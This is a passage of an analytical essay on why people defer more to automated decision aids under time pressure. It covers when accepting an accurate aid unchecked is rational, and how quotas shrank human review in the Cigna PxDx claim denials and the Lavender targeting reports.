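Payne and colleagues then tested whether people adapt as the simulation suggests. Sixteen students at Duke University chose among four gambles, each with four possible prizes of up to $9.99. They had 15 seconds for each of 20 problems and unlimited time for each of the other 20. Students in a pilot study had taken about 50 seconds per problem with no time limit.

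The deadline cut the number of items participants looked at per problem from 35 to 17, counting repeat looks, and the time they spent on each item from 0.67 to 0.49 seconds. They gave slightly more of their time to the most likely outcome (40 per cent instead of 37). They also moved a little more often between gambles on the same outcome, as someone using elimination by aspects would, and less often between outcomes of the same gamble. This change in search order is the most direct evidence that they switched strategies, but it was small and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059).

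Ten other students had 25 seconds instead of 15. They also sped up, and there were weak signs that they concentrated on the most likely outcome, but they did not change the order in which they examined the gambles. The researchers suggest that people under time pressure first work faster, then ignore less important information, and change strategy only if that is not enough. They inferred this order by comparing two small groups and did not observe anyone moving through these stages as the deadline tightened.

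The same order could explain why Rice's hurried participants relied more on the aid while Rieger and colleagues' luggage searchers showed no sign of doing so. The luggage searchers may have coped by working faster and more selectively, but the stronger time pressure in Rice's experiments could have forced people to change strategy.

The Duke students also needed practice with the deadline. In the first 20 problems, their accuracy was 0.33 with the deadline and 0.63 without it. In the last 20, it was 0.63 with the deadline and 0.61 without it. If people have to learn which shortcut suits a deadline, staff may use a new aid differently in their first hurried shift than they eventually will.

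People also adapt less well when a task has conflicting goals. *When time is money* reports experiments in which taking longer had a cost, even without a fixed deadline. Participants generally adapted, but under this pressure, those told to put accuracy first had a lower expected payoff than those told to save effort. Staff who are told to be careful may likewise keep checking advice when they would do better to accept it.

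### Calling the automation in a strike-planning task

Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, tested the idea with an optional tool. Participants planned a missile strike by matching missiles to missions, either by hand or by asking the computer for a plan. The computer's plans broke none of the fixed rules but were usually not the best available. The researchers analysed data from 16 participants, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so the results may not apply to trained strike planners.

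Participants had five minutes for each scenario. In the high-pressure scenario, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to revise the plan. The odds of calling the automation more often were about twice as high in this scenario (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42), and performance did not differ reliably between the scenarios.

The new orders, rather than the deadline, may have caused some of this increase. They made the existing plan wrong, so participants had a good reason to ask for another one even if they had plenty of time. A scenario with the same new orders and five more minutes would have separated the two effects. Asking for a plan also didn't always mean accepting it. The best performer under high pressure asked the automation for a plan after the new orders arrived, then reassigned a pair of missiles.

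Boussemart and colleagues found no significant change in strategy, which seems to contradict the idea that people had switched to an easier one. They measured strategy by counting three common sequences of actions, such as browsing the missiles, selecting one and creating a match. One sequence included a call to the automation, but participants rarely called it more than twice, so a change in that sequence would have been hard to detect with 16 people. Calling the automation more often is also arguably a change of strategy.

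Some participants refused to use the automation because they thought they could do better by hand, and most of these people said that learning how it worked was not worth the effort. Payne and his colleagues describe this kind of weighing, although these participants considered the effort of learning to use the tool as well as the effort of using it. Several others realised afterwards that they should have called the automation when the orders changed, but had felt too pressured to think of it. Choosing a strategy also takes thought, and a deadline can leave too little time for it.

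### Starting from the advice and stopping early

People may also begin with a number they have just seen, called an anchor, and adjust it until it seems about right. If they run out of time, they stop closer to the anchor.

For example, suppose an AI estimates that 60 per cent of the cells in an image are tumour cells, but a pathologist who examined the image fully would say 40. The pathologist starts at 60 and comes down by 5 points for every two seconds of looking. After eight seconds the estimate reaches 40, but a four-second deadline stops it at 50. The pathologist has not decided to trust the AI and may not realise how much its estimate has affected the answer.

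The effect should reverse if people give their own estimate first. The pathologist then starts at 40 and adjusts towards the AI's 60, so a deadline leaves the final answer closer to 40. This would explain why Cao and colleagues' participants followed the AI less when they had less time for the final decision, although they may also have kept their first answer because that took the least effort.

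### A head start for the advised answer

Anchoring suits numerical estimates, but many aids give one of two answers. For such decisions, psychologists often use the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of evidence. Chen and Krajbich (2018), in *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, write each step as

R(next) = R(now) + v + noise.

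Suppose an officer is comparing two faces, and the aid's verdict is "same person". Let R be the officer's evidence so far for "same person". At each moment the officer notices a little more, which changes R by an average of v, the drift rate, plus random noise, because a glance can mislead. The officer answers "same person" if R reaches an upper threshold, a, and "different people" if R falls to zero. Setting the thresholds further apart makes the answer slower but more accurate. Under time pressure people bring them closer together, while the drift rate generally stays the same.

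The total usually starts halfway between the thresholds. An officer who expects the aid to be right may start closer to its answer, and so need less evidence to agree than to disagree. If z is the starting point and the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, the chance of ending at the aid's answer is

(1 − e^(−2vz)) / (1 − e^(−2va)).

The table applies this to an officer whose evidence drifts towards the correct answer at 0.5 per unit of time. The thresholds are 2 apart when the officer is unhurried and 1 apart when hurried, and the head start is 0.25.

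| | Unhurried | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| No head start: follows right advice | 73% | 62% |
| No head start: follows wrong advice | 27% | 38% |
| Head start: follows right advice | 83% | 83% |
| Head start: follows wrong advice | 39% | 65% |

Without a head start, hurrying only makes the officer's answers more random, so both rates move towards 50 per cent. With a head start, a hurried officer accepts many more of the aid's mistakes and gains almost nothing when the aid is right. This is because hurrying halves the distance from the midpoint to the aid's threshold, so the same head start covers half of that distance instead of a quarter.

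Chen and Krajbich developed this explanation for decisions about sharing money. In their experiment, 102 people chose between keeping slightly more for themselves and giving slightly more to someone else. When they had two seconds to decide, generous people became more generous and selfish people more selfish, as expected if the option they usually favour had a head start. They still decided faster when they had a stronger preference, so they were apparently still weighing the options.

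The most direct test of advice under time pressure is *Under Pressure* (van Rossum, 2025), a master's thesis at Utrecht University. Seventy-four people judged patterns resembling QR codes, with advice from an AI or a human that was right 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Advice affected decisions mainly by shifting their starting point towards agreement, and this shift was stronger with good advice and under time pressure.

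With AI advice, people who had enough time started further from the poorer AI's answer than from the opposite one. Time pressure reduced this bias but did not make people rely more on the better AI. With human advisers, time pressure increased agreement only when the advice was good. If the thesis is right, a deadline can increase reliance on an AI by making people less inclined to reject its advice. That would be an improvement if the advice they had been rejecting was right more often than not.

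Advice may instead affect how people interpret the evidence. An officer who has seen "same person" might notice the similar noses and overlook the different ears, which would change the drift rate rather than the starting point. *Norm compliance affects perceptual decisions through modulation of a starting point bias* reports that other people's choices shifted the starting point in two experiments. But *Earlier social information has a stronger influence on judgments* cites several studies in which social information acted gradually, through the drift rate. An effect on the drift rate takes time to build up, so a deadline should weaken it.

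It is hard to tell a head start from a change in drift by fitting the model to people's answers. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of these models in traffic research, points out that the drift, thresholds and starting point can trade off against each other in estimation. Different combinations can therefore fit the same answers about equally well. An experimenter could get better evidence by varying whether the advice appears before the faces or halfway through, since only the earlier advice can shift the starting point.

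### Stress and self-doubt

Stress may make people concentrate on whatever is most noticeable, such as a red frame around an X-ray, and miss less obvious evidence. This resembles the second stage in Payne's account, except that people would focus on what stands out instead of what is most important. If so, stress would increase reliance only on aids that are hard to overlook. It could reduce reliance on an aid that people must remember to open, as some of the strike-planning participants reported. McGuire and Bernkopf's experiment also counts against stress as a general explanation, because stressed participants without a deadline did not follow the AI more often.

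People might also follow advice because they know they have rushed and so trust their own answer less. Hua and colleagues' results give this little support, since their participants were about as confident after a short look as after a long one. But a deadline on answering might reduce confidence more than a short look does, because people cut off while still deciding know they have not finished.

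*Prolonged visual perceptual changes induced by short-term dyadic training* uses a method that could help explain why deadlines push people towards advice. Participants judged an image, rated their confidence, saw a partner's choice and judged again. The researchers modelled the revised decision as a new accumulation of evidence, which could be biased towards the person's first answer or the partner's. Adding a deadline could show whether hurried people are drawn less to their own first answer or more to the advice.

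### Telling the explanations apart

All of these explanations can account for more agreement under time pressure, so accuracy and agreement rates are not enough to distinguish them. The explanations differ more clearly in what they predict about how long people take, whether people move part of the way towards a numerical recommendation, and what people do when the deadline is lifted.

| Explanation | Response times | Numerical answers | After the deadline is lifted |
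|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a cheaper strategy | Very short when people accept without checking, on easy and hard cases alike | Often exactly the aid's number | People check again, unless they have learned that accepting pays |
| Stopping early | The longer people take, the further they get from the anchor | Part of the way between the anchor and their own view | The effect ends as soon as they take longer |
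| Head start | Agreeing is faster than disagreeing, and easy cases are faster than hard ones | No prediction from the two-answer model | The head start remains but matters less as people become more careful |
| Stress | No clear pattern | Closer to whatever is most noticeable | Reliance falls as people calm down |
| Self-doubt | People accept more advice after slow, uncertain first answers | Larger moves when they are less sure | Reliance falls once they have had time to form a proper answer |

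The students in Rice's retention study kept complying with the aid, which best fits the explanation that deadlines change people's choice of strategy. Early stopping or a head start could explain this only if the students also kept answering quickly, as people in the alien experiments did after the timers were removed. Response times from the second session would help show whether the students had learned to follow the aid or had just kept hurrying.

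Average weight of advice can also fail to distinguish anchoring from a lower-effort strategy. In the pathology experiment, average reliance on the AI was about 0.5, which could mean that every expert moved halfway to its estimate, as anchoring would predict, or that they saved effort by copying half of its estimates and ignoring the rest. Counting how many final estimates exactly matched the AI's, with and without the countdown, would show whether time pressure made the experts copy more often or just move a little further.

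## When is it rational to follow an accurate aid without checking it?

Someone who accepts every recommendation makes the same mistakes as the aid. Checking can catch some of those mistakes, but people who check will also sometimes overrule the aid when it is right. Following the aid without checking is more accurate whenever checking would add more mistakes than it removes. This happens easily with a very accurate aid, because most of its advice is right and a person who overrules it is usually wrong.

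### The override ratio

Suppose an aid chooses between two answers and is right with probability a. A person who checks its advice overrides wrong advice with probability r and right advice with probability f. With only two answers, overriding wrong advice always gives the right one, so the person's accuracy is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)r.

The first part is the right advice the person keeps, and the second is the wrong advice they override. Accepting everything gives an accuracy of a, which is higher when

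r/f < a/(1 − a).

The left side is the override ratio, which is how many times more likely the person is to override wrong advice than right advice. The right side is how many times the aid is right for each time it is wrong.

The face-matching system in the experiment by Hua and colleagues was right 92.3 per cent of the time, or about 12 times for every mistake. Checking its advice would therefore improve accuracy only if the user was more than about 12 times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice. For someone who catches 60 per cent of the system's mistakes, checking helps only if they override less than about 5 per cent of its right answers. If the aid is right 70 per cent of the time, the ratio only has to exceed about 2.3, and the same person can override up to about 26 per cent of its right answers before checking reduces accuracy.

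Judging from the published averages, the participants rejected roughly 27 per cent of the system's wrong verdicts and 17 per cent of its right ones, a ratio of about 1.6, far short of 12. Checking at that ratio would improve accuracy only if the system were right less than about 62 per cent of the time. Their final accuracy was between 77.6 and 79.8 per cent, depending on how long they saw the faces, so accepting every verdict would have raised it by 12.5 to 14.7 percentage points. An officer who can look at the faces again after seeing the verdict might do better.

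### How a deadline changes the ratio

A short deadline leaves people with poorer evidence, so they catch fewer of the aid's mistakes (a lower r) and, if they still trust their own judgement, overrule more of its right answers (a higher f). But a deadline can also make people less willing to overrule the aid, whether it is right or wrong, which lowers both r and f. If the aid is right 92.3 per cent of the time, a one-point drop in f offsets a 12-point drop in r. This could explain why hurrying helped in Rice's experiments when the aid was highly reliable.

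An ideal user would overrule the aid only on strong evidence. According to signal detection theory, that evidence should be at least a/(1 − a) times as likely if the aid is wrong as if it is right, where a is the probability that the aid is right. The table applies this rule to an invented officer who works with the system that is right 92.3 per cent of the time. Alone, the officer is right on 77 per cent of face pairs when unhurried and 69 per cent when hurried (a d′ of 1.5 and 1.0), and is just as accurate on the pairs the system gets wrong.

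| When the officer overrules the system | Pace | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | Ratio | Correct answers per 1,000, compared with deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On every disagreement | unhurried | 77% | 23% | 3.4 | 150 fewer |
| On every disagreement | hurried | 69% | 31% | 2.2 | 232 fewer |
| Only on strong evidence | unhurried | 18% | 0.8% | 23 | 7 more |
| Only on strong evidence | hurried | 2.4% | 0.14% | 17 | 0.5 more |

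Checking need not lower accuracy, because a person can look and still follow the aid. But with the accurate aid, a hurried look adds at most one correct answer in 2,000, so the officer might as well not look. With an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time, checking adds up to 106 correct answers per 1,000 for the unhurried officer and up to 47 for the hurried one. A deadline roughly halves the value of checking this poorer aid, but the check is still well worth making.

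### How close people come to the best use of an aid

People often fall short of this standard even when they have plenty of time. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked people to judge whether random-dot images were mostly blue or mostly orange. Participants first saw the answer from an aid that was right 93 per cent of the time, and the image then stayed on screen until they responded. Across three experiments with 113 people, participants were right on about 84 per cent of images alone and 90 per cent with the aid, compared with the 93 per cent they would have reached by always following it.

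The researchers compared this performance with seven methods of combining a person's judgement with the aid's. The table shows how much higher or lower sensitivity (d′) would have been with each method than participants' actual sensitivity.

| Method | Difference in d′ |
|---|---|
| Average the two sets of evidence, giving more weight to the better judge | +1.00 |
| Average the two sets of evidence equally | +0.92 |
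| Use the best threshold after each verdict from the aid | +0.69 |
| Answer "orange" if either the person or the aid does | +0.46 |
| Follow whichever judge is better and ignore the other | +0.29 |
| Follow the aid in 93 per cent of disagreements | +0.11 |
| Toss a coin in every disagreement | −0.27 |

The aid was usually the better judge, and participants did worse than if they had deferred to it. Their own view of the image was still useful, and their performance without the aid suggests they could have reached roughly 95 per cent with the best thresholds. They did lean towards the aid's answer, but moved their thresholds only about half as far as they should have. Adding points for correct answers in the third experiment made no clear difference.

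The gap between actual and optimal performance seems to be widest when deferring to the aid would help most. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment in which 127 people did a similar task at different levels of difficulty, with aids of different reliability. The gap was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. Hurrying also makes a task harder, so people under time pressure may lose more of the benefit of a good aid, unless the deadline is short enough to stop them overruling it.

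Results with poor aids can look better than they are. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, compared aids that were right 60, 85 and 96 per cent of the time, and found that the two better aids improved people's discrimination. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis which tested the same three accuracy levels, found that people came closer to using the aid optimally as it got worse. This happens because the best way to use a very poor aid is to ignore it, which takes no skill.

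People can lose accuracy by overruling an aid too often, too rarely, or on the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the loss due to frequency from the loss due to choosing the wrong cases. Its baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better. Its benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and picks the better answer each time. The paper then calculates what an ideal decision-maker would score if forced to follow the AI as often as the real participants did. The gap between this score and the benchmark is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the rest of the participants' loss comes from choosing the wrong cases.

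Guo and colleagues applied this to three published experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this task that always following it would have beaten participants' performance with every kind of assistance. Even the ideal decision-maker gained little from seeing the person's answer. In another, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test, with an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants beat the baseline but remained far below the benchmark. They followed the AI somewhat too often, but this barely lowered their performance. Most of their shortfall came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions. Showing them where the AI tended to fail might therefore have helped, but telling them to trust it less would have made little difference.

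Some people check well enough to beat their aid, as the light reliers did in the alien experiments by Swaroop and colleagues. That AI gave the best answer only 1.5 times as often as a flawed one. The ratio they needed to beat it was somewhat higher than 1.5, because a person choosing among several medicines can reject a bad recommendation and still pick a bad medicine.

### The cost of checking

The comparison so far has assumed that checking takes no time. Suppose instead that a check adds 25 seconds to a case. The unhurried officer, who gains seven correct answers from 1,000 checks, then spends about an hour checking for each extra correct answer. With the 70 per cent aid, each extra correct answer takes about four minutes. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on the value of a correct answer and what else the officer could do with the time.

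Holstein and colleagues include this cost in a model of someone who can either accept an AI's answer or solve the problem alone. A correct answer earns a reward, a wrong one brings a penalty, and solving the problem takes effort. Comparing the expected payoffs shows that the person should accept the AI's answer when

person's accuracy − AI's accuracy < effort cost / (reward + penalty).

Suppose a correct answer earns 10 pence, a wrong one costs 10 pence, and avoiding the effort of working out the answer is worth 2 pence to the person. Working it out is then worthwhile only if it raises their chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points. Someone who would be right 90 per cent of the time alone should therefore accept the answers of any AI that is right more than 80 per cent of the time. If the AI is less accurate than they are, they lose some accuracy, but the effort saved is worth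 more to them. The trade may not be worthwhile for their employer, who bears most of the cost of the mistakes.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether the effort of checking an AI affects how much people rely on it. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. When people saw only the suggestion, they accepted more wrong ones in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, as we would expect if people check less when checking takes more work. Highlighting the AI's route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, where tracing a marked path takes far less effort than finding one. Wrong routes went through a wall, so people could see the mistake by following the line. Explanations that were easier to check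 reduced overreliance more.

In another of the five studies, higher pay for correct answers also lowered overreliance. In most of the others, participants received a flat $4, so accepting every suggestion cost them no money. In *Raising the Stakes*, by contrast, participants facing higher stakes took longer but tended to accept more wrong advice. Higher stakes can make people try harder, but that may not help if they can't tell when the AI is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from a qualitative analysis of where AI hints helped. Hints worked when they made an answer easier to verify, for example by directing people to one claim in a long text, and failed when checking them took more effort than people's first answers had.

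A check can also be short or long. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models how long a reviewer should spend checking an AI's draft for mistakes. Suppose every 10 seconds of checking catches half of the remaining mistakes, and further checking is not worth the time once the chance of a remaining mistake falls to 1 per cent. A reviewer should then spend 30 seconds on each draft from an AI that is wrong 8 per cent of the time, 10 seconds if it is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and none if it is wrong 1 per cent of the time or less. In the first two cases, 1 per cent of drafts still contain a mistake after checking. A better AI therefore saves the reviewer time, but it does not reduce the mistakes that get through until its error rate falls below 1 per cent.

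Time pressure raises the remaining risk of error at which further checking stops being worthwhile. If the reviewer's time becomes twice as valuable, that risk rises from 1 to 2 per cent, each check gets 10 seconds shorter, and twice as many mistakes get through. This is a rational response to a shortage of time. A reviewer who wrongly believes that the AI errs on 2 per cent of drafts instead of 8 will also spend too little time checking, and will let mistakes through in 4 per cent of drafts. In this example, underestimating the error rate by a factor of four causes about two and a half times as great a loss as overestimating it by the same factor, so a reviewer who is unsure should lean towards distrust. These results assume that a reviewer never "corrects" something that was right, and *Counting the Bandages* tests two of its predictions on AI reviewers, not people.

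When time is fixed, checking one case takes time from the others, so checking every case can produce fewer right answers than checking none. Suppose someone has 30 minutes for 100 cases. Accepting the aid's advice takes 5 seconds per case, and checking it adds another 25. The aid is right 70 per cent of the time, and checking raises this to 81 per cent. Someone who checks everything finishes only 60 cases and gets about 49 right, while someone who accepts everything gets 70 right. The best plan is to accept 48 recommendations and check the other 52, which gives about 76 right answers.

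### When one error is worse or more common

The model has also treated both kinds of error as equally bad. If they are not, the two sides of the comparison need different weights, and deference is the better policy when

r/f < a/(1 − a) × (cost of wrongly overriding / cost of wrongly accepting).

Suppose missing an impostor is five times as bad as stopping a genuine traveller. The officer's override ratio then has to exceed 12/5, or 2.4, when the face-matching system reports "same person", and 60 when it reports "different people". The officer should therefore be more willing to question an all-clear than a warning, but a short deadline interrupts a thorough search for what the aid has missed more than it interrupts other kinds of checking.

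The value of a also differs between the two verdicts, and depends on how common impostors are. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, the supplement to *Leaving money on the table*, bases the ideal threshold after each cue on the chance that a target is present given that cue. Half of the pairs that Hua and colleagues showed were mismatches, but few real travellers are impostors. Suppose there are 100 among 100,000 travellers and the system is right about 92.3 per cent of each group. It flags 92 impostors and about 7,700 genuine travellers. Its overall accuracy is still 92.3 per cent, but nearly 99 per cent of its warnings are wrong, and an officer who deferred to them would stop thousands of genuine travellers. Its all-clears are right about 12,000 times for every mistake, so second-guessing them is pointless unless missing an impostor is extraordinarily harmful. A border agency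 would probably set the system to flag far fewer people. Even so, accuracy in a test is a poor guide to whether to accept a particular verdict when the mix of cases has changed.

### Reasons not to defer

Average accuracy can also hide a group for which the aid works badly. Suppose a system is right about 95 per cent of travellers in a group of 900 and 68 per cent in a group of 100. Its overall accuracy is again 92.3 per cent, but a user needs an override ratio of 19 for the larger group and only about 2.1 for the smaller one. An officer with a ratio of 5 should defer on the larger group and check the smaller one. If the officer always deferred, the smaller group would make up a tenth of the travellers but bear over 40 per cent of the mistakes. The officer can avoid this only if someone has measured accuracy separately for each group and the officer is not also worse at judging the people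 the system gets wrong.

People sometimes know things the aid does not. A passport officer may notice that a traveller can't give the date of birth on the document, which is strong evidence of fraud however similar the faces are. Information like this raises r with little effect on f, because it seldom points to fraud when the traveller is genuine. Most laboratory experiments exclude it by giving the person and the aid the same image, though it may be the best reason to have a person at the desk. But an officer needs time to ask the question, so a deadline can remove this advantage before it affects how well the officer compares faces.

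Rare, catastrophic errors are a stronger objection to judging a policy by its accuracy. Suppose a baggage system's all-clear is right 999 times in 1,000, and missing a bomb is 10,000 times as bad as opening a harmless bag. Opening 1,000 cleared bags does about a tenth as much harm as missing the one bomb among them, so the rational policy is to open them all, even though 999 of the searches would count as errors. If screeners don't have time to open every bag, accepting the all-clears may be the best they can do, but the sensible response is to give them more time or add staff.

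An organisation may also have employed the reviewer to catch the aid's mistakes. A reviewer who always defers has an r of zero and catches none, even if deferring is rational in each case. The organisation pays for a check that doesn't take place, and may accept a less accurate aid because it believes the reviewer is catching errors. Hua and colleagues' results suggest that making the reviewer look harder would not necessarily help. If nobody can reach the required override ratio in the time available, the organisation has to make checking easier, allow more time for it, or stop counting the review as a safeguard.

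Staff who never check the system cannot tell whether it is still accurate enough to follow unchecked. If a software update or a new type of passport lowered its accuracy from 92.3 to 70 per cent, they would have no way to notice. A small audit would usually reveal the decline. In 50 randomly chosen cases, careful examiners would expect to find about four mistakes at the old accuracy and 15 at the new one. If ten or more mistakes triggered an alarm, the audit would miss the decline about 4 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm less than 1 per cent of the time. The audit is worthwhile even if it corrects almost no mistakes, because it shows whether staff should keep following the system in all the other cases.

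*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) treats this value of information more formally, in scenarios where language models decide whether to test an imperfect collaborator. Skipping the test was the best choice in 32 of 74 scenarios. In 17 scenarios, neither available test would have lowered later costs, even if free. In another example, saving money at the start limited learning that would have improved later decisions. A check is therefore more useful early in a long period of use than near its end, and has no value if no result would change what the user does.

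### Checking when the aid is unsure

Many aids can report how confident they are, so a user can defer on some cases and check others. Suppose the 92.3 per cent system is confident on 800 of 1,000 pairs and right on 783 of them, but unsure on the other 200 and right on only 140. To improve on deference, a user would need an override ratio of about 46 for the confident verdicts, but only about 2.3 for the unsure ones.

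An unhurried officer as good as the one in the earlier table gains about 21 correct answers by checking only the 200 low-confidence verdicts and requiring the right amount of evidence to overrule them. Checking all 1,000 without the confidence reports gained seven. At 25 seconds each, the 200 checks take about 83 minutes, compared with nearly seven hours for all 1,000. If the officer has to hurry through the 200, the gain falls to about nine, so the time saved by skipping the high-confidence ones is better spent checking the 200 carefully.

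Selective checking depends on accurate confidence reports. The officer never checks the 17 verdicts that the system gets wrong with high confidence, and if a new mix of cases adds more of these mistakes, the officer will miss them too. An audit therefore has to include confident verdicts.

People may also ignore an aid's reports of its confidence. In two of the experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, participants who saw a number for the strength of the aid's evidence did no better than those who saw only "blue" or "orange". A simple rule, such as overruling the aid only when the number was low, would have helped them. Bartlett and McCarley then tried different formats for the aid's judgements in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, but the format did not change how much people depended on them. Tatasciore and colleagues found that stating the aid's confidence did not help people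 accept and reject advice more accurately on missions for uncrewed vehicles. A system could avoid relying on people to interpret the number by accepting its own confident verdicts and sending only the rest to a person.

Even then, the person has to be good at judging the cases the aid is likely to get wrong. The face-matching network gave each pair a similarity score and classified scores of 0.4 or more as the same person. The six verdicts that Hua and colleagues reversed had scores between 0.28 and 0.47, because they chose pairs close to the threshold. Sending every pair in that range to a person would have flagged all six mistakes for review. But participants judged slightly fewer than half of those pairs correctly before they saw any advice, which is no better than chance.

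## What happens when reviewers must clear algorithmic decisions by quota?

A quota fixes the average time per case even if nobody sets a time limit. A claims reviewer who has seven hours to clear 840 cases has 30 seconds for each. Suppose it takes three minutes to check a case properly and five seconds to sign it off unchecked. The table shows how many cases the reviewer can check and still meet the quota.

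| Cases per shift | Average seconds per case | Share the reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 180 | 100% |
| 280 | 90 | 49% |
| 840 | 30 | 14% |
| 2,520 | 10 | 3% |
| 5,040 | 5 | 0% |

Suppose also that the system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, and that a check catches 60 per cent of the system's mistakes and never overturns a right decision. With 140 cases, the reviewer catches about four of seven mistakes. With 840, the reviewer has time to check only 120, chosen at random, and again catches about four mistakes, now out of 42. The override rate falls from 3 per cent to 0.4 per cent, although the reviewer trusts the system no more than before.

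The same arithmetic can give the maximum share of cases a reviewer could have checked. If the reviewer averages 10 seconds per case and a real check takes at least a minute, the reviewer can have checked at most one case in six.

### Cigna's PxDx system

Cigna, an American health insurer, uses a process called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") to decide whether to pay for certain tests and treatments that patients have already had. Software checks whether the diagnosis on the bill is one for which Cigna considers the procedure medically necessary. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. If it isn't, the claim goes to one of the company's doctors, called a medical director, who signs the denial.

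In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. According to internal documents, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50 denials. If it takes at least 30 seconds to open and read a patient's file, an average of 1.2 seconds means the doctors read the file in at most 4 per cent of cases. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records.

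The number of denials per doctor also suggests that reviews were very short, independently of the reported average. According to a Cigna spreadsheet, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than 10 seconds for each. Former Cigna doctors confirmed that the spreadsheet's figures were total denials, and Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about them.

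Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared, though ProPublica does not describe a fixed quota. The system's economics also depended on speed. An ordinary denial required a nurse and a doctor to look at the claim and could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for many inexpensive tests. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, and estimated that it would deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, less than an ordinary review would have cost, so fast denials of this test would replace automatic payment rather than careful review.

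Cigna (2023) responded that the media had misrepresented a process for speeding up payments to doctors. In a fuller statement, Cigna said that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that 94 per cent of the claims it reviews are paid automatically, and that its denials make up less than 1 per cent of all claims. It added that physicians can resubmit a claim with a corrected code, and that the software only matches codes and uses no algorithms or AI. These points suggest that the harm from a typical denial may be small, but they do not show how long a doctor spends on one. Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details.

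It is unclear whether longer reviews would have changed many decisions. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark*, a trade commentary, points out that many insurers, including Medicare, have rules about which diagnoses justify a test. If the decision depends only on whether two codes match, a doctor has nothing to add and 1.2 seconds is long enough. But after Cigna told one patient, Nick van Terheyden, that his vitamin D test was not medically necessary, an outside doctor read his medical record and concluded that the test was necessary.

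Appeals are a poor guide to how many other denials were wrong, because Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. ProPublica later reported that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans win about 80 per cent of their appeals against refusals to authorise treatment in advance, which are a different kind of decision. If PxDx appeals succeeded at the same rate, 4 per cent of denials would be overturned, and we still wouldn't know how many of the 95 per cent that nobody appealed were wrong.

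### The lawsuits over PxDx

Policyholders sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse its doctors of using PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". In March 2025, the judge dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for denied benefits but allowed them to amend, as Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reported. He let some plaintiffs pursue claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in members' interests). According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), he did so because Cigna's rules required a doctor to evaluate the need for care. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

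Two named plaintiffs remain after a third left the case in August 2026 (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the trial date is 30 November 2027 (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026). The court has not yet decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

### Twenty seconds per target

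+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'*, published in April 2024 with the news site Local Call, cited anonymous Israeli intelligence sources who said that a system called Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants during the first weeks of the war in Gaza. One source said the people reviewing its output often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike.

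Common Dreams reprinted remarks from a source identified as B., who described doing dozens of these reviews a day. At 20 seconds each, even 60 reviews would take only 20 minutes, so the number of cases alone does not explain why the reviews were so short. The reviewers may have had other work or seen no reason to look longer. An intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews also described constant pressure to provide more targets.

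B. said that the reviewers eventually checked only that the target was a man, which they could tell from the person's voice. This check would catch the mistake if Lavender had marked a woman. But B. also said that Lavender could identify the wrong person if a suspect had given his phone to a son or brother, and the check would miss that mistake however long the reviewers spent on it.

Ynetnews reports that the army approved wide use of Lavender after a random sample suggested it was 90 per cent accurate. If that rate held for all 37,000 people it marked, about 3,700 were marked wrongly. The reasoning in the section on when to follow an aid unchecked implies that 90 per cent accuracy cannot justify skipping the check when a mistake may kill someone.

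The Israeli military (IDF) denies using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It describes the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. This contradicts the sources' account of what the system does, but less directly than it first appears, because the IDF describes what its rules require while the sources describe what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds the two accounts partly compatible, and argues that bringing data together differs from analysing it.

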